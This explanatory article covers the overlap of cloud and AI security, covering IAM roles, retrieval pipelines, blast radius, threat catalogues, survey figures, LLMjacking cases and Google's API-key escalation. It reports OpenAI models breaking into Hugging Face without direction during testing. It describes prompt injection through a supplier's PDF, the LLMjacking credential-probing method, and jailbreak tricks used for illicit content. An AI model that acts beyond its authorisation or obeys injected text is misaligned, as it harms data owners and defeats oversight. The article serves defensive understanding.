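# Where cloud security and AI security meet: the identities, APIs and data pipelines they share

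## What does an AI system take from the cloud it runs on?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and ready-made software services from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Cloud security controls who can use those rented resources and what they can do with them. AI security, a younger field, aims to stop people from stealing a model, corrupting it, or steering it through the text it reads. The two fields overlap because a model depends on cloud services to sign in, store files and reach databases. The provider and the customer split the job of protecting those services, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility.

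A principal is any person, program or service that a cloud can identify and grant permissions to. Identity and access management (IAM) is the cloud system that controls which principals may perform which actions on which resources. A role is a set of permissions that a principal takes on by receiving temporary credentials. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Almost everything that happens in a cloud, from starting a machine to reading a file, begins with an API call.

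### One question to an invoice assistant

A wholesaler's accounts department might use an invoice assistant, a small web application built around a hosted model. A cloud provider or AI company runs the hosted model, and customers call it through an API. The suppliers' invoices are PDF files in object storage, a service that keeps whole files under names in top-level folders called buckets. Programs read and write these files over an API. The payment records are in a database. Marta, an accounts clerk, types, "Have we paid Holm Timber's March invoice?"

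| Step | Identity in use | API called | Data store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta signs in | Marta's staff account | The company's single sign-on service | Staff directory |
| The application fetches temporary credentials | The role `invoice-assistant` | The machine's metadata service | None |
| The application sends the question to the model | `invoice-assistant` | The hosted model's API | None |
| The application searches the invoices | `invoice-assistant`, and behind it the search service's own role | The retrieval and storage APIs | The bucket `supplier-invoices` and an index built from it |
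| The application looks up the payment | `invoice-assistant` | The database connection | The `payments` database |
| The cloud records the calls | The provider's logging service | The audit log | Log storage |

Only the first row uses Marta's own identity. The company's sign-on service checks her password and second factor, then confirms her identity to the application. She doesn't have or need a cloud account. From the second row on, requests to the cloud use the assistant's identity.

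### Fixed keys and temporary credentials

An application has to show that it is allowed to call the model. The easy way is to use an API key, a fixed string that lets anyone who has it use a service until someone revokes it. A developer only has to paste the key into the application's settings.

Such keys vary in how much they identify the caller. According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, a standard key ties a request to a project for billing and quota but identifies no principal, so IAM can't check the caller's permissions. Until its owner adds restrictions, the key works from anywhere and with any API that accepts keys. Google also offers keys bound to a service account, an identity for a program rather than a person. A request with a bound key runs with that account's permissions, but a default policy stops customers from creating such keys until an administrator lifts it. On Bedrock,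 Amazon's service for hosted models, even a long-term key is tied to an identity. Generating one also creates an IAM user with the policies the developer selected, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, which recommends long-term keys only for trying out the service.

The other way is for the application to take on a role. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that a role's credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS refuses any request made with them. The application requests a new set before the old one expires, and gets it only if it still has permission. Until they expire, these credentials work almost exactly like permanent ones, but a copied set stops working within hours, whereas someone who copies a long-term key can use it until the copying is noticed. Bedrock's short-term keys fall between the two. Each is a single string,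 like any API key, but it carries the permissions of the principal that generated it and expires after twelve hours or when the session that produced it ends, whichever comes first.

A program with no stored secret still has to prove that it is allowed to use the role. It does this through the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine from which programs on that machine fetch their temporary credentials. An administrator attaches the role to the machine, the application sends a web request to the address, and the reply contains an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* documents two versions of the service. The newer version requires the program to request a separate token first and send it with the request for credentials, while the older version answers a single request with no token. Being on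 the right machine takes the place of a password, so every application on the machine can fetch the same credentials.

This sharing matters because one machine often runs many programs. Companies commonly package a program as a container, which bundles it with the files it needs, and use a system called Kubernetes to run their containers. Kubernetes groups related containers into a pod and places each pod on a node, a machine in the cluster. Containers on a node share the kernel, the core of its operating system, and Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, notes that one kernel flaw is enough for a program to escape its container. Each pod can have its own Kubernetes service account, which all three big cloud providers can map to short-lived cloud credentials. The assistant's pod can then hold the `invoice-assistant` role while another pod on the same node holds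 a different one.

### How IAM decides

Every request that the assistant now makes goes to IAM for a decision. The wholesaler's administrator has attached a rule to the invoice bucket, and these four lines are its core:

```
"Effect": "Allow", "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/invoice-assistant"},
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::supplier-invoices/*",
"Condition": {"DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-07-01T00:00:00Z"}}
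```

The long strings are Amazon's full names for resources, and S3 is its object storage. The policy lets the role `invoice-assistant` read any file in the bucket `supplier-invoices` until the end of June 2027. The assistant cannot delete an invoice, because no rule allows it to. AWS's *How IAM works* explains that AWS denies every request by default, an explicit allow in any policy overrides that default, and an explicit deny in any policy overrides every allow. A company can also set limits across all its accounts, and a request has to fall within those too.

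Permissions can be attached to the principal or to the resource, and within a single account an allow in either place is enough. The rule above therefore does not reserve the invoices for the assistant, because any other role whose own policy allows reading every bucket can read them too. Keeping that role out requires an explicit deny. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* gives the example of a user, Carlos, who has full access to one bucket and a deny on every bucket with "log" in its name. When Carlos tries to save a file to a log bucket, AWS refuses. It would have refused even without the deny, since no allow covered that bucket, but the deny would still block Carlos if an administrator later carelessly granted access to every bucket. It would also block Carlos from a bucket called "catalogue", because that name contains "log".

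Conditions can test the caller's network address, the time, or a label on the resource, but not the reason for the request, because the information AWS gathers for the decision includes nothing about the conversation that led to it. IAM evaluates a read of Holm Timber's invoice the same way whether or not Marta asked about Holm Timber.

### The model, the documents and the database

Once it has credentials, the application sends Marta's question to the model. On Bedrock, this call needs its own permission, `bedrock:InvokeModel`. The application also sends descriptions of two tools, one that searches invoices and one that looks up payments. These tools make the assistant an agent, which is a language model in a loop that can call tools to carry out a task. In Podala Narasimha's breakdown of the loop, the agent receives a goal, reasons over its input text, selects a tool and its arguments,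 takes in the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. Each result becomes part of the model's input on the next pass, so anything a tool returns can affect which tool the model picks next.

The model outputs structured text that names a tool and its arguments, and the application's code makes the call, as AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* describes. Bedrock can also run the tool for the application if the developers register the tool with Bedrock. Model output leads to a cloud action only when code that holds a credential carries it out, and here that credential belongs to `invoice-assistant`.

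The model's first output names the search tool. This tool uses retrieval (often abbreviated RAG), which fetches documents from a store and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A service does most of the work before Marta asks her question. Following the procedure in AWS's *Turning data into a knowledge base*, it extracts the text of each invoice, splits it into chunks, and uses a second model to convert each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for chunks with similar meaning. It stores these lists in an index. When Marta's question arrives, the service converts it in the same way, finds the nearest chunks and adds them to the prompt. The model then receives Marta's question and Holm Timber's invoice as a single text. To confirm the total, the application opens the original PDF in the bucket, which is the request that the four-line rule allows.

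The index is effectively a second copy of the invoices. If a clerk deletes a PDF from the bucket, its text stays searchable until someone syncs the two. The search service has its own role, as AWS's *Create a knowledge base by connecting to a data source* specifies, and it reads the bucket under that role rather than under Marta's identity or the assistant's. In this design, nothing checks whether Marta may see a given invoice unless the developers build that check into the application.

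On the next pass, the model's output names the payment tool, with the invoice number as its argument. Applications used to log in to databases with a stored password, and many still do. AWS's *IAM database authentication for MariaDB, MySQL, and PostgreSQL* describes an alternative in which the application uses its role to generate a token that serves as the password and expires after fifteen minutes. The token is needed only to log in, so a connection that is already open can outlast it. The database's own permissions, which are separate from IAM, determine what the assistant can do over that connection. A careful administrator gives it a database user that can read payments but not change anything.

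The wholesaler's developers could write each of these connections by hand, but developers increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. The application acts as host and runs one client for each server, and each server offers a set of tools. Under the design in the MCP documentation, the host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the part it needs. The main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release notes of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That release moved the tool's name into the header of each request, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without reading the rest.

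Authorization is optional in MCP. If a remote server requires it, the client presents an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application use another within stated limits, called scopes. A separate authorization server issues the token, after checking with the user if necessary, and the client then makes requests on that user's behalf. With such a token, the payment lookup can run with Marta's authority, whereas the role credential carries only the assistant's. Passing a person's authority through a longer chain of programs is harder.

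The model now has the invoice and the payment record, and it generates the answer that the company paid on 9 April. Meanwhile the cloud has been writing its audit log. For a request made with role credentials, AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* shows an "AssumedRole" entry with the name of the role and a session name. An administrator can also require a field for the original user. That helps little here, because the application fetches one set of credentials for everybody in the accounts department, so there is no single user to enter. The database login is missing from the log because CloudTrail doesn't record logins that use the fifteen-minute token.

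### From raw data to a deployed model

Before the wholesaler used the hosted model, the model's maker had collected the data, trained the model and deployed it, all on infrastructure that the wholesaler never sees. Companies also do this themselves on a smaller scale. For example, the wholesaler might want its own model to sort incoming invoices by type of expense.

The pipeline starts with several years of scanned invoices in a storage bucket. A processing worker, a program that takes files from storage one at a time, opens each scan, extracts the text, discards what it cannot read and writes the rest to a second bucket in a uniform format. The worker runs in a container inside a pod, and its role lets it read from the first bucket and write to the second. Opening a file means running code on it, and PDFs, images and compressed archives each need their own decoder, which the developers usually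 take from a third-party library.

A training job then reads the cleaned data repeatedly on nodes with graphics processors. With each pass it adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. It saves copies of the weights along the way so that it can resume after a crash, and writes the final weights to a third bucket. To deploy the model, a serving program loads those weights into memory on another node and opens an API. The invoice assistant can call that API much as it calls the hosted model.

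A cloud platform treats a model's weights like any other file. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model, which is its weights, architecture and training history, from that of a workload, which is a particular running process. A workload credential proves which process is making a call, but not what that process will do. A model card, the document in which developers describe a model's training data and intended use, offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. A serving program that loads the newest file in the weights bucket will deploy whatever file is there. Unless the developers add a check, such as comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with one they recorded after training, their confidence in the model depends on which principals can write to that bucket.

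Least privilege, an old rule in cloud practice, means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. Under that rule, this pipeline needs three roles. The worker doesn't need access to the weights, the training job doesn't need access to the raw scans, and the serving program only needs to read the third bucket. A single role for the whole pipeline takes less time to set up, but it also lets the program that opens suppliers' PDFs overwrite the model.

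## Which threats are new where the two overlap, and which are old?

Giving the wholesaler's whole pipeline a single role is an ordinary mistake in cloud administration, but it can lead to a corrupted model. Many threats in this field similarly combine an old weakness with a new consequence. Security teams separate the two with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they might want, and how they could get it.

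### Assets, attackers and routes

The wholesaler's data includes the invoices, the index built from them and the payment records. Its credentials are worth stealing for the access they give. A thief who copies the weights of its expense model gets a trained model without paying to train it, and altering the weights changes how the model sorts invoices. Computing time is also valuable. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen credentials to run hosted models at the victim's expense. The last asset is an agent's ability to act through its tools. The invoice assistant can only look things up, but if the developers gave it a tool for sending payments, control of the assistant would probably be worth more to a thief than the records.

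Attackers differ mostly in what they start with. Someone who finds a key in published code has a credential. An employee like Marta has a login and may want records she isn't supposed to see. Whoever controls a library that the processing worker uses has code running inside the worker's pod. A supplier can only send a PDF, which the assistant will later read. The attacker may also be an AI model. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, without anyone directing them, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

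An attack can run from the cloud to the model or from the model to the cloud from these starting points. In the first case, the attacker gets a cloud permission and uses it to read the model's inputs, swap its weights, change the documents it retrieves or run up its bill. An attacker who starts from the model needs no cloud permission. Prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, can lead the model to name a tool, which the application's code then calls with the assistant's credentials.

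An intruder can also combine the two directions. One who can write to the invoice bucket but cannot read the payments database could plant a document in the bucket, wait for the assistant to retrieve it, and have the assistant read the database. A list of the intruder's own permissions would not show this route.

### Calculating the blast radius

The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can reach after taking it over. To calculate it, start with the component's own permissions. Add the permissions of every identity that it can take on or cause to act. Then do the same for each identity just added, and repeat until a round adds nothing. In symbols, let I₀ be the set containing only the component's identity, and let

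Iₙ₊₁ = Iₙ ∪ {every identity that a member of Iₙ can take on or cause to act}.

An account has a finite number of identities, so the set eventually stops growing. The blast radius is every resource that at least one identity in the final set can reach.

Suppose the wholesaler's account holds twelve resources. Seven are buckets for invoices, raw scans, cleaned text, weights, audit logs, payroll files and backups. Two are databases, one for payments and one for customer orders. The other three are the invoice index, the model that answers Marta and the model that makes embeddings.

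The assistant's narrow role gives it direct access to three of these: the answering model, the invoice bucket and the payments database. It can also trigger the search service, whose role gives access to the index and the embedding model. The search service can't assume another role or trigger anything else, so the total is five.

Now suppose a developer adds two wildcards to the role to stop "access denied" errors. One permits every storage action on every bucket (`s3:*` on `*`), and the other permits the assistant to take on any role that will admit it (`sts:AssumeRole` on `*`). The assistant can now reach all seven buckets, the answering model and the payments database, for a total of nine. The search service adds its two as before. The assistant can also take on the role of a nightly backup job, which admits any principal in the account and can read both databases and the payroll files.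 This adds the customer orders. Because the assistant can now write to the pipeline's buckets, it can also feed files to the worker, the training job and the serving program, but their roles give it access to nothing new.

| Round | Narrow role | Resources | Wildcard role | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `invoice-assistant` | 3 | `invoice-assistant` | 9 |
| 1 | adds the search service | 5 | adds the search service, the backup job and the three pipeline roles | 12 |
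| 2 | adds nothing | 5 | adds nothing | 12 |

Comparing five resources with twelve understates the difference, because the count leaves out what the assistant can do to each one. The narrow role itself only lets it read invoices and payments, while the wildcard role lets it delete the backups, overwrite the weights and erase the audit log. GuidePoint Security's *Cloud Security 2026* puts overly permissive identity policies first among cloud misconfigurations, because one compromised account with wildcard permissions can give access to a whole environment.

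A hasty repair may not help much either. If the administrator denies the assistant's role access to the payroll bucket, the assistant can still reach it by taking on the backup role, whose permissions replace its own. The administrator would have to put the deny on the bucket itself, with an exception for the real backup job, or restrict who can take on the backup role.

The calculation needs a complete list of identities and what each can use, and few companies seem to have one. Organizations have 109 machine identities for every human one, according to Palo Alto Networks research cited in Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*. Most organizations could explain what their AI agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access or which systems could inherit that access.

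The closure is also an upper bound. The search service's role can write to the index, but the assistant can't make the service write arbitrary data there, because the service's code doesn't accept such requests. An ordinary program is often permitted to do much more than a caller can make it do. People who work on AI security disagree about how much of that difference remains when the program is an agent.

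### The dispute over what is new

One camp holds that most AI incidents are familiar cloud failures: leaked keys, excess permissions, exposed storage. Tenable (2025), a company that sells tools for finding security weaknesses, presented this view using a survey it had commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry association. According to the survey report, many security programs are "still treating AI as fundamentally novel" when they could apply proven cloud and identity principles. Campus Technology's *Hybrid and AI Expansion Outpacing Cloud Security* (2025) lists the causes of AI-related breaches that respondents gave: exploited software vulnerabilities (21%), flaws in AI models (19%), insiders (18%) and misconfigured cloud settings (16%). Three of these four could have appeared in a 2015 report. But flaws in AI models came second, two percentage points behind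 software vulnerabilities, so the list supports the familiar-failures view less strongly than Tenable suggests.

Incident investigations support the same conclusion. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed more than 750 serious incidents and found that attackers had exploited identity weaknesses in 89% of its investigations, according to the company's *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity*. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* adds that the team traced over 90% of breaches to preventable gaps such as misconfigurations and excessive trust in identities. These findings are better evidence than questionnaire answers because investigators examined each case. But they cover intrusions of every sort, so they can't show that attacks on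 AI systems follow the general pattern. SANS Internet Storm Center concluded of the Hugging Face break-in that "the techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not," and recommended least privilege and short-lived credentials, which it might also have recommended against a human intruder.

The other camp starts from what an administrator assumes when granting a role. The backup job's code copies the same tables every night, and an administrator can read that code. If the job's role is somewhat too broad, the extra permissions go unused unless somebody breaks into the program. The invoice assistant chooses its next tool based on the text in front of it, and some of that text comes from suppliers. Anyone whose invoice contains the right text can therefore get the assistant to use a permission it has never used before. IAM would record this as a permitted call by the usual role. NHI Mgmt Group,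 which publishes on machine identities, objects that access reviews "assume stable actors". In a companion analysis, it argues that least privilege is no longer enough when an actor can change its intent, tools and timing mid-session.

Attackers have steered ordinary programs through their inputs for decades, but prompt injection can't be fixed the way those older attacks can. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. A program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority is also an old problem, known as the confused deputy. Programmers stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a user's question and the invoice it concerns as one text. Tenable wants AI treated as familiar, but its *Cybersecurity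 Snapshot* describes prompt injection as a risk that companies have to keep managing because no simple patch removes it.

Both camps would remove the wildcards from the assistant's role, but they disagree about whether that is enough. The narrower role puts payroll and the backups out of reach. But the assistant has to read invoices and payments to do its job, so a hostile invoice can still make it look up every supplier's records. For this case, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, proposes a further rule called least agency. Aikido, a security vendor, explains it as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. The wholesaler could apply the rule by having the application take the supplier's name from Marta's question before the model receives any documents, then refuse lookups for other suppliers during that request.

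Those who see these attacks as familiar failures seem right about how far an attack spreads, because conventional permissions set that limit. Their opponents are right that a new group of people can start an attack, without holding a key or exploiting a bug in the code. If a company fixes only its permissions, that group can still reach everything the assistant legitimately needs.

### How the catalogues divide the ground

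Security teams usually build threat models from entries in public catalogues, which draw the line between cloud and AI in different places. The best known is ATT&CK, which covers attackers' methods and comes from MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization. It groups the methods into tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them). The release of 13 October 2026 lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company systems, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

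MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional models "remain essential" but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. ATLAS is smaller, with 66 techniques in its September 2025 release, but it has been growing fast. A project with sixteen companies helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and new releases now come out every month.

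MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. Techniques graded "feasible" have worked in a research or academic setting. A defender who treats all ATLAS entries as equally urgent will spend money on attacks that nobody has yet seen outside a laboratory.

The boundary between the two catalogues is shifting. An ATT&CK entry on invisible text characters, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, already mentioned that attackers may use them to hide prompt injections in emails. The October 2026 release added AI-focused techniques to the main catalogue for company systems.

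OWASP's lists rank weaknesses, while MITRE's catalogues describe attackers' techniques. OWASP's 2026 list for agents starts with goal hijack, in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the next three as tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and compromised tools or other supply-chain components. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents among the lower entries. According to the security vendor Astrix, cited by NHI Mgmt Group, three of the top four risks involve identities and delegated trust.

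A separate OWASP list from 2025 covers threats to non-human identities, which are any identities that software uses. The Cloud Security Alliance counts AI agents among them, along with service accounts and OAuth apps. *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation, gives the English names of the ten entries, which include leaked secrets, excess privileges, long-lived secrets and identities that several programs share. None of the ten requires a language model, and an administrator could apply the whole list to a nightly backup job.

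Suppose a supplier hides instructions in a PDF and the assistant then looks up every other supplier's payments. ATLAS classifies the hidden text as prompt injection, and OWASP's agent list classifies the attack as goal hijack followed by tool misuse. The list for non-human identities covers this attack only if the role had more permissions than it needed, which it didn't here. A company that checked its assistant against that list alone could pass every item and still be open to the attack.

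### What the surveys measured

Surveys might settle the dispute if they could show how often each kind of attack happens, but two widely quoted figures from 2025 are far apart. *State of Cloud Security Report 2025* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) found that 99% of organizations had experienced an attack on an AI system within a year. *The State of Cloud and AI Security 2025* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the report behind Tenable's argument, found that 34% of organizations with AI workloads had suffered an AI-related breach. Palo Alto Networks rebuilt its questionnaire the next year, and *The State of Cloud Security Report 2026* (2026) gives a third figure.

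| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, September–October 2025 | 2,800 executives and practitioners in ten countries, at companies with revenue of $100 million or more | At least one attack on an AI system in the past year | 99% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, May 2025 | 1,025 IT and security professionals | An AI-related breach so far | 34% of those with AI workloads |
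| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | 2,800 professionals in the same ten countries, with the same revenue floor and at least 500 employees | An incident tied to an AI agent's excess permissions in the past year | 38% |

Part of the gap comes from terminology, because a breach is an attack that succeeded, and not every attack does. The 2025 Palo Alto report blurs this distinction. It calls data theft through assistants or plugins the most common "breach path", at 47%, but shows the same number in a chart of attacks, where prompt injection or manipulated output is at 43%.

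A more serious problem with the 99% figure is that only 75% of the companies had an AI system in production, so at least 24% must have reported an attack on AI that they were not yet running in production. Some may have been thinking of trials, or of assistants bought from other firms. More strikingly, every organization in the survey reported all ten kinds of security incident it asked about, including data breaches and long-term stealth attacks. A year later, with the new questionnaire and a similar sample, 21% reported a data breach, and a fall from 100% to 21% in one year is implausible. The 2025 question may have asked whether each kind of incident had become more or less common, with no way to answer "we had none", but this is a guess. The report's stated margin of error, 1.9 percentage points, accounts for sampling error but not for the wording of questions.

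The 2025 report gives 41% as the yearly increase in the number of attacks on APIs, and the press release from Palo Alto Networks (2025) and SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks warns that AI is driving a surge in cloud* (2025) repeat this. Palo Alto Networks' *Where Cloud Security Stands Today and Where AI Breaks It* (2025) instead says that attacks on APIs increased "for 41% of organizations". The second version is probably right, because the report charts the 41% beside a 32% for long-term stealth attacks, which it explains as the share of organizations that saw an increase.

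The 34% breach figure is more modest, but sources disagree about whom it describes. In the CSA survey, 55% of organizations used AI for active business needs and another 34% were experimenting with it. Campus Technology applies the breach figure to the 55%, which would be about 190 respondents, or 19% of the sample. SecurityBrief Asia's *Most organisations neglect key security in rapid AI adoption* (2025) applies it to everyone who had adopted AI, pilots included, which would be about 310 respondents, or 30%. "AI-related" is also a loose label, since the listed causes include insiders and misconfigured cloud settings. The figure therefore counts breaches that involved an AI system, whether or not anyone attacked through the model.

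In an IBM study, a still lower share of organizations, 13%, reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and another 8% didn't know whether they had been breached (Techgoondu, 2025). Of those breached, 97% had no access controls for AI. That is little evidence that familiar security failures caused the breaches unless we also know what share of unbreached organizations lacked such controls.

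The sponsors sell products that their findings support. Palo Alto's 2025 report ends with several paragraphs on its own cloud-security platform, which it says the new AI threats demand. Tenable paid for the CSA survey and helped with the questionnaire, although CSA's researchers analyzed the answers, and the report recommends the kind of unified, preventive checking that Tenable sells. This doesn't make the answers false, but all these surveys record what people said had happened to their employers, and none sorts confirmed incidents by whether the attacker came in through a cloud credential or through the model's input. Even the 38% from 2026, the most specific of the figures, doesn't separate the two, because an agent with excess permissions can do harm after a hostile prompt, a stolen token or a mistake.

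## What can someone do with a stolen AI key or cloud credential?

For years, people who found an AWS key in published code mostly used it to send spam through Amazon's email service, rent machines to mine cryptocurrency, or give themselves more permissions. During 2024 they also began using Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models, according to *When AI Gets Hijacked*, a report by the identity-security company Permiso. Providers charge for every request to a hosted model, so access to someone else's account is immediately worth money, and the thief doesn't have to install anything.

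Of all the permissions that the wholesaler's `invoice-assistant` role holds, LLMjacking needs only the one for calling the model.

### A web server and ten AI services

Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, written for the security company Sysdig, described the case that gave LLMjacking its name. Intruders used a flaw that had been public since 2021 to break into a web server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They copied cloud credentials from the server and used them to enter the victim's cloud account.

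The attackers had a script that tested credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Bedrock and the model services of Azure and Google Cloud. It checked for access without sending any model a real question. On Bedrock, it sent an otherwise normal request with the maximum answer length set to minus one, which is invalid. An error about the length meant the credentials could use the model, while an "access denied" error meant they couldn't. The script also checked whether the account kept copies of prompts and answers, which Bedrock does only if the customer turns that on.

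The script's code mentioned OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that forwards users' prompts to AI services. It sends each prompt with a key from a pool that its operator supplies, so the operator can sell access without revealing the keys. Brucato's team saw requests with this program's signature that used the stolen credentials, and concluded that the attackers meant to resell access. That inference is reasonable, though the team did not observe a sale.

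### Where the $46,000 a day comes from

Brucato estimated that such an attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. The figure is a ceiling, calculated from prices and quotas and not from anyone's bill. Models charge by the token, a word or a fragment of one. Claude 2 then cost $0.008 per thousand tokens of input and $0.024 per thousand tokens of output, an average of $0.016. Bedrock let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, meaning each of Amazon's separate groups of data centers, and the estimate supposes that the thief uses four regions around the clock:

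```
500 thousand tokens × $0.016     = $8 a minute in one region
$8 × 60 minutes × 24 hours       = $11,520 a day in one region
$11,520 × 4 regions              = $46,080 a day
```

The simple average assumes equal amounts of input and output. The total would be $23,040 with input alone and $69,120 with output alone. Long chats probably cost closer to the lower figure, because a chat program usually resends the whole conversation with each new message.

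Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the possible cost above $100,000 a day, because Sysdig thought newer models such as Claude 3 Opus could cost a victim two to three times as much. That would raise the earlier estimate to between $92,000 and $138,000. Thieves had also stopped limiting themselves to models the victim already used. Bedrock customers had to request access to a model before calling it, and thieves now tried to make that request themselves, so a company could be billed for Opus even if it had never used it.

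Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests made with stolen credentials, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, mostly sexual. One user seemed to be a student at a Russian university getting help with a degree project about a chatbot. Sanctions block legal access to the models there. Heavy use can also exhaust the victim's quota, so that its own application stops getting answers.

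### An experiment with a leaked key

Permiso had investigated several such thefts at its clients. Almost all started with a key exposed on GitHub, the site where developers publish code. None of the clients had been recording prompts, so Permiso couldn't tell what the thieves wanted. In June 2024 it set up a decoy AWS account with prompt recording turned on, then deliberately leaked the account's key.

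| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Permiso puts the key in a file on GitHub. Strangers try it on Bedrock within minutes. AWS detects the leak and notifies Permiso the same day. |
| 1 August | AWS detects the exposed key again and applies its quarantine policy, which doesn't cover Bedrock. |
| 5 August | One actor's requests to the models rise steeply. |
| 6 August | AWS blocks the account's further use of Bedrock. |
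| 2 October | AWS adds Bedrock to the quarantine policy. |

Over two days the account processed more than 75,000 requests, nearly all from one network address in Moldova. The prompts showed that someone was using the stolen access to run a commercial sex-chat service. A small share of the conversations involved the sexual exploitation of children. The operator had used well-known tricks to get this content past the model's restrictions. Permiso couldn't identify the service.

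The bill was $3,500, according to Krebs on Security (2024). That is less than five cents a request and about $1,750 a day, or 4% of Brucato's ceiling of $46,000 a day. One decoy account isn't enough to establish what a typical theft costs, and AWS stopped this theft about 35 hours after the surge began. Still, the ceiling is a poor estimate of a victim's likely bill.

AWS objected that the researchers had ignored basic security practice by publishing a key and had then chosen not to act on the warnings. This is fair about the length of the episode, since an owner who revoked the key on 25 June would have lost very little. But the experiment also tested what AWS does when the owner does nothing, as a busy or absent owner might. AWS took 37 days to quarantine the key, and the quarantine didn't block the service the thieves were using. The quarantine policy is a list of forbidden actions, so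 a quarantined key can still do anything the list omits. AWS has to remember to extend the list whenever it launches a service that thieves would want to use.

### The Google keys that became secrets

Permissions can also grow without anyone editing them. Google told developers for years that certain API keys were safe to publish, since the keys only told Google which project to bill. Suppose that in 2022 the wholesaler put a map of its depots on its website. The events that followed would match those described by Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, which Truffle Security, the maker of a tool for finding leaked keys, published in February 2026:

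1. A developer creates a key for Google Maps and pastes it into the web page, as Google's instructions direct. Any visitor can read the key, but it gives access to nothing private.
2. Years later, a colleague enables the API for Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same Google Cloud project to try out an idea.
3. The Maps key now works for Gemini too. Google sends no warning, and the key on the web page looks the same as before.

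Google keys were unrestricted by default, so they also worked with any API that somebody later enabled in the project. Leon therefore calls this privilege escalation rather than a misconfiguration. The developer who created the key followed the instructions, and the one who later enabled another API had no reason to think about the map.

A visitor who copied the key could run up the wholesaler's Gemini bill, use up its quota, and read any documents its staff had uploaded through the Gemini API. Truffle searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. The count doesn't measure how many keys gave access to private files or were abused, and it leaves out mobile apps. The security firm Quokka found more than 35,000 different Google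 keys in a scan of 250,000 apps, PPC Land reports, but each key works with Gemini only if its project has the Gemini API enabled and the key's restrictions allow it.

Truffle reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behavior was intended. Truffle then sent examples from Google's own sites, including a key that had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When Truffle tried that key on Gemini, it received a list of available models. On 2 December Google reclassified the report as a bug, and in January it accepted the label of privilege escalation. It began blocking the exposed keys Truffle had listed, but the underlying design was still in place when Truffle's 90-day deadline ran out on 19 February 2026.

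Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes how Google introduced its general fixes in stages. On 7 May, Google blocked unrestricted keys that had long been dormant. According to Google's notice to developers, Gemini has rejected all unrestricted keys since 19 June, so the wholesaler's old Maps key no longer works with it. Keys created in Google AI Studio, the company's site for Gemini developers, are now "auth keys", each of which belongs to a service account and works only with Gemini by default.

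In the last stage, which Google scheduled for September 2026, Gemini stops accepting standard keys altogether. Until then, according to Google's documentation, standard keys with explicit restrictions continue to work, so a published key whose owner had allowed both Maps and Gemini would still expose the project. Anyone who has such a key can check whether it still works by sending Gemini one request with it, and should replace it either way.

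Developers told Truffle about large bills in the meantime. A small-business owner in Canada reported a bill of $10,000, a member of Truffle's chat community reported $1 million, and a developer on Reddit reported $82,000 within 48 hours of a key being stolen. These are the victims' own accounts, and nobody has published the invoices. The Reddit figure averages $41,000 a day. If it is accurate, a thief can run up charges at close to the rate Brucato calculated, although the two figures involve different companies' models and prices.

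### Counting leaked keys

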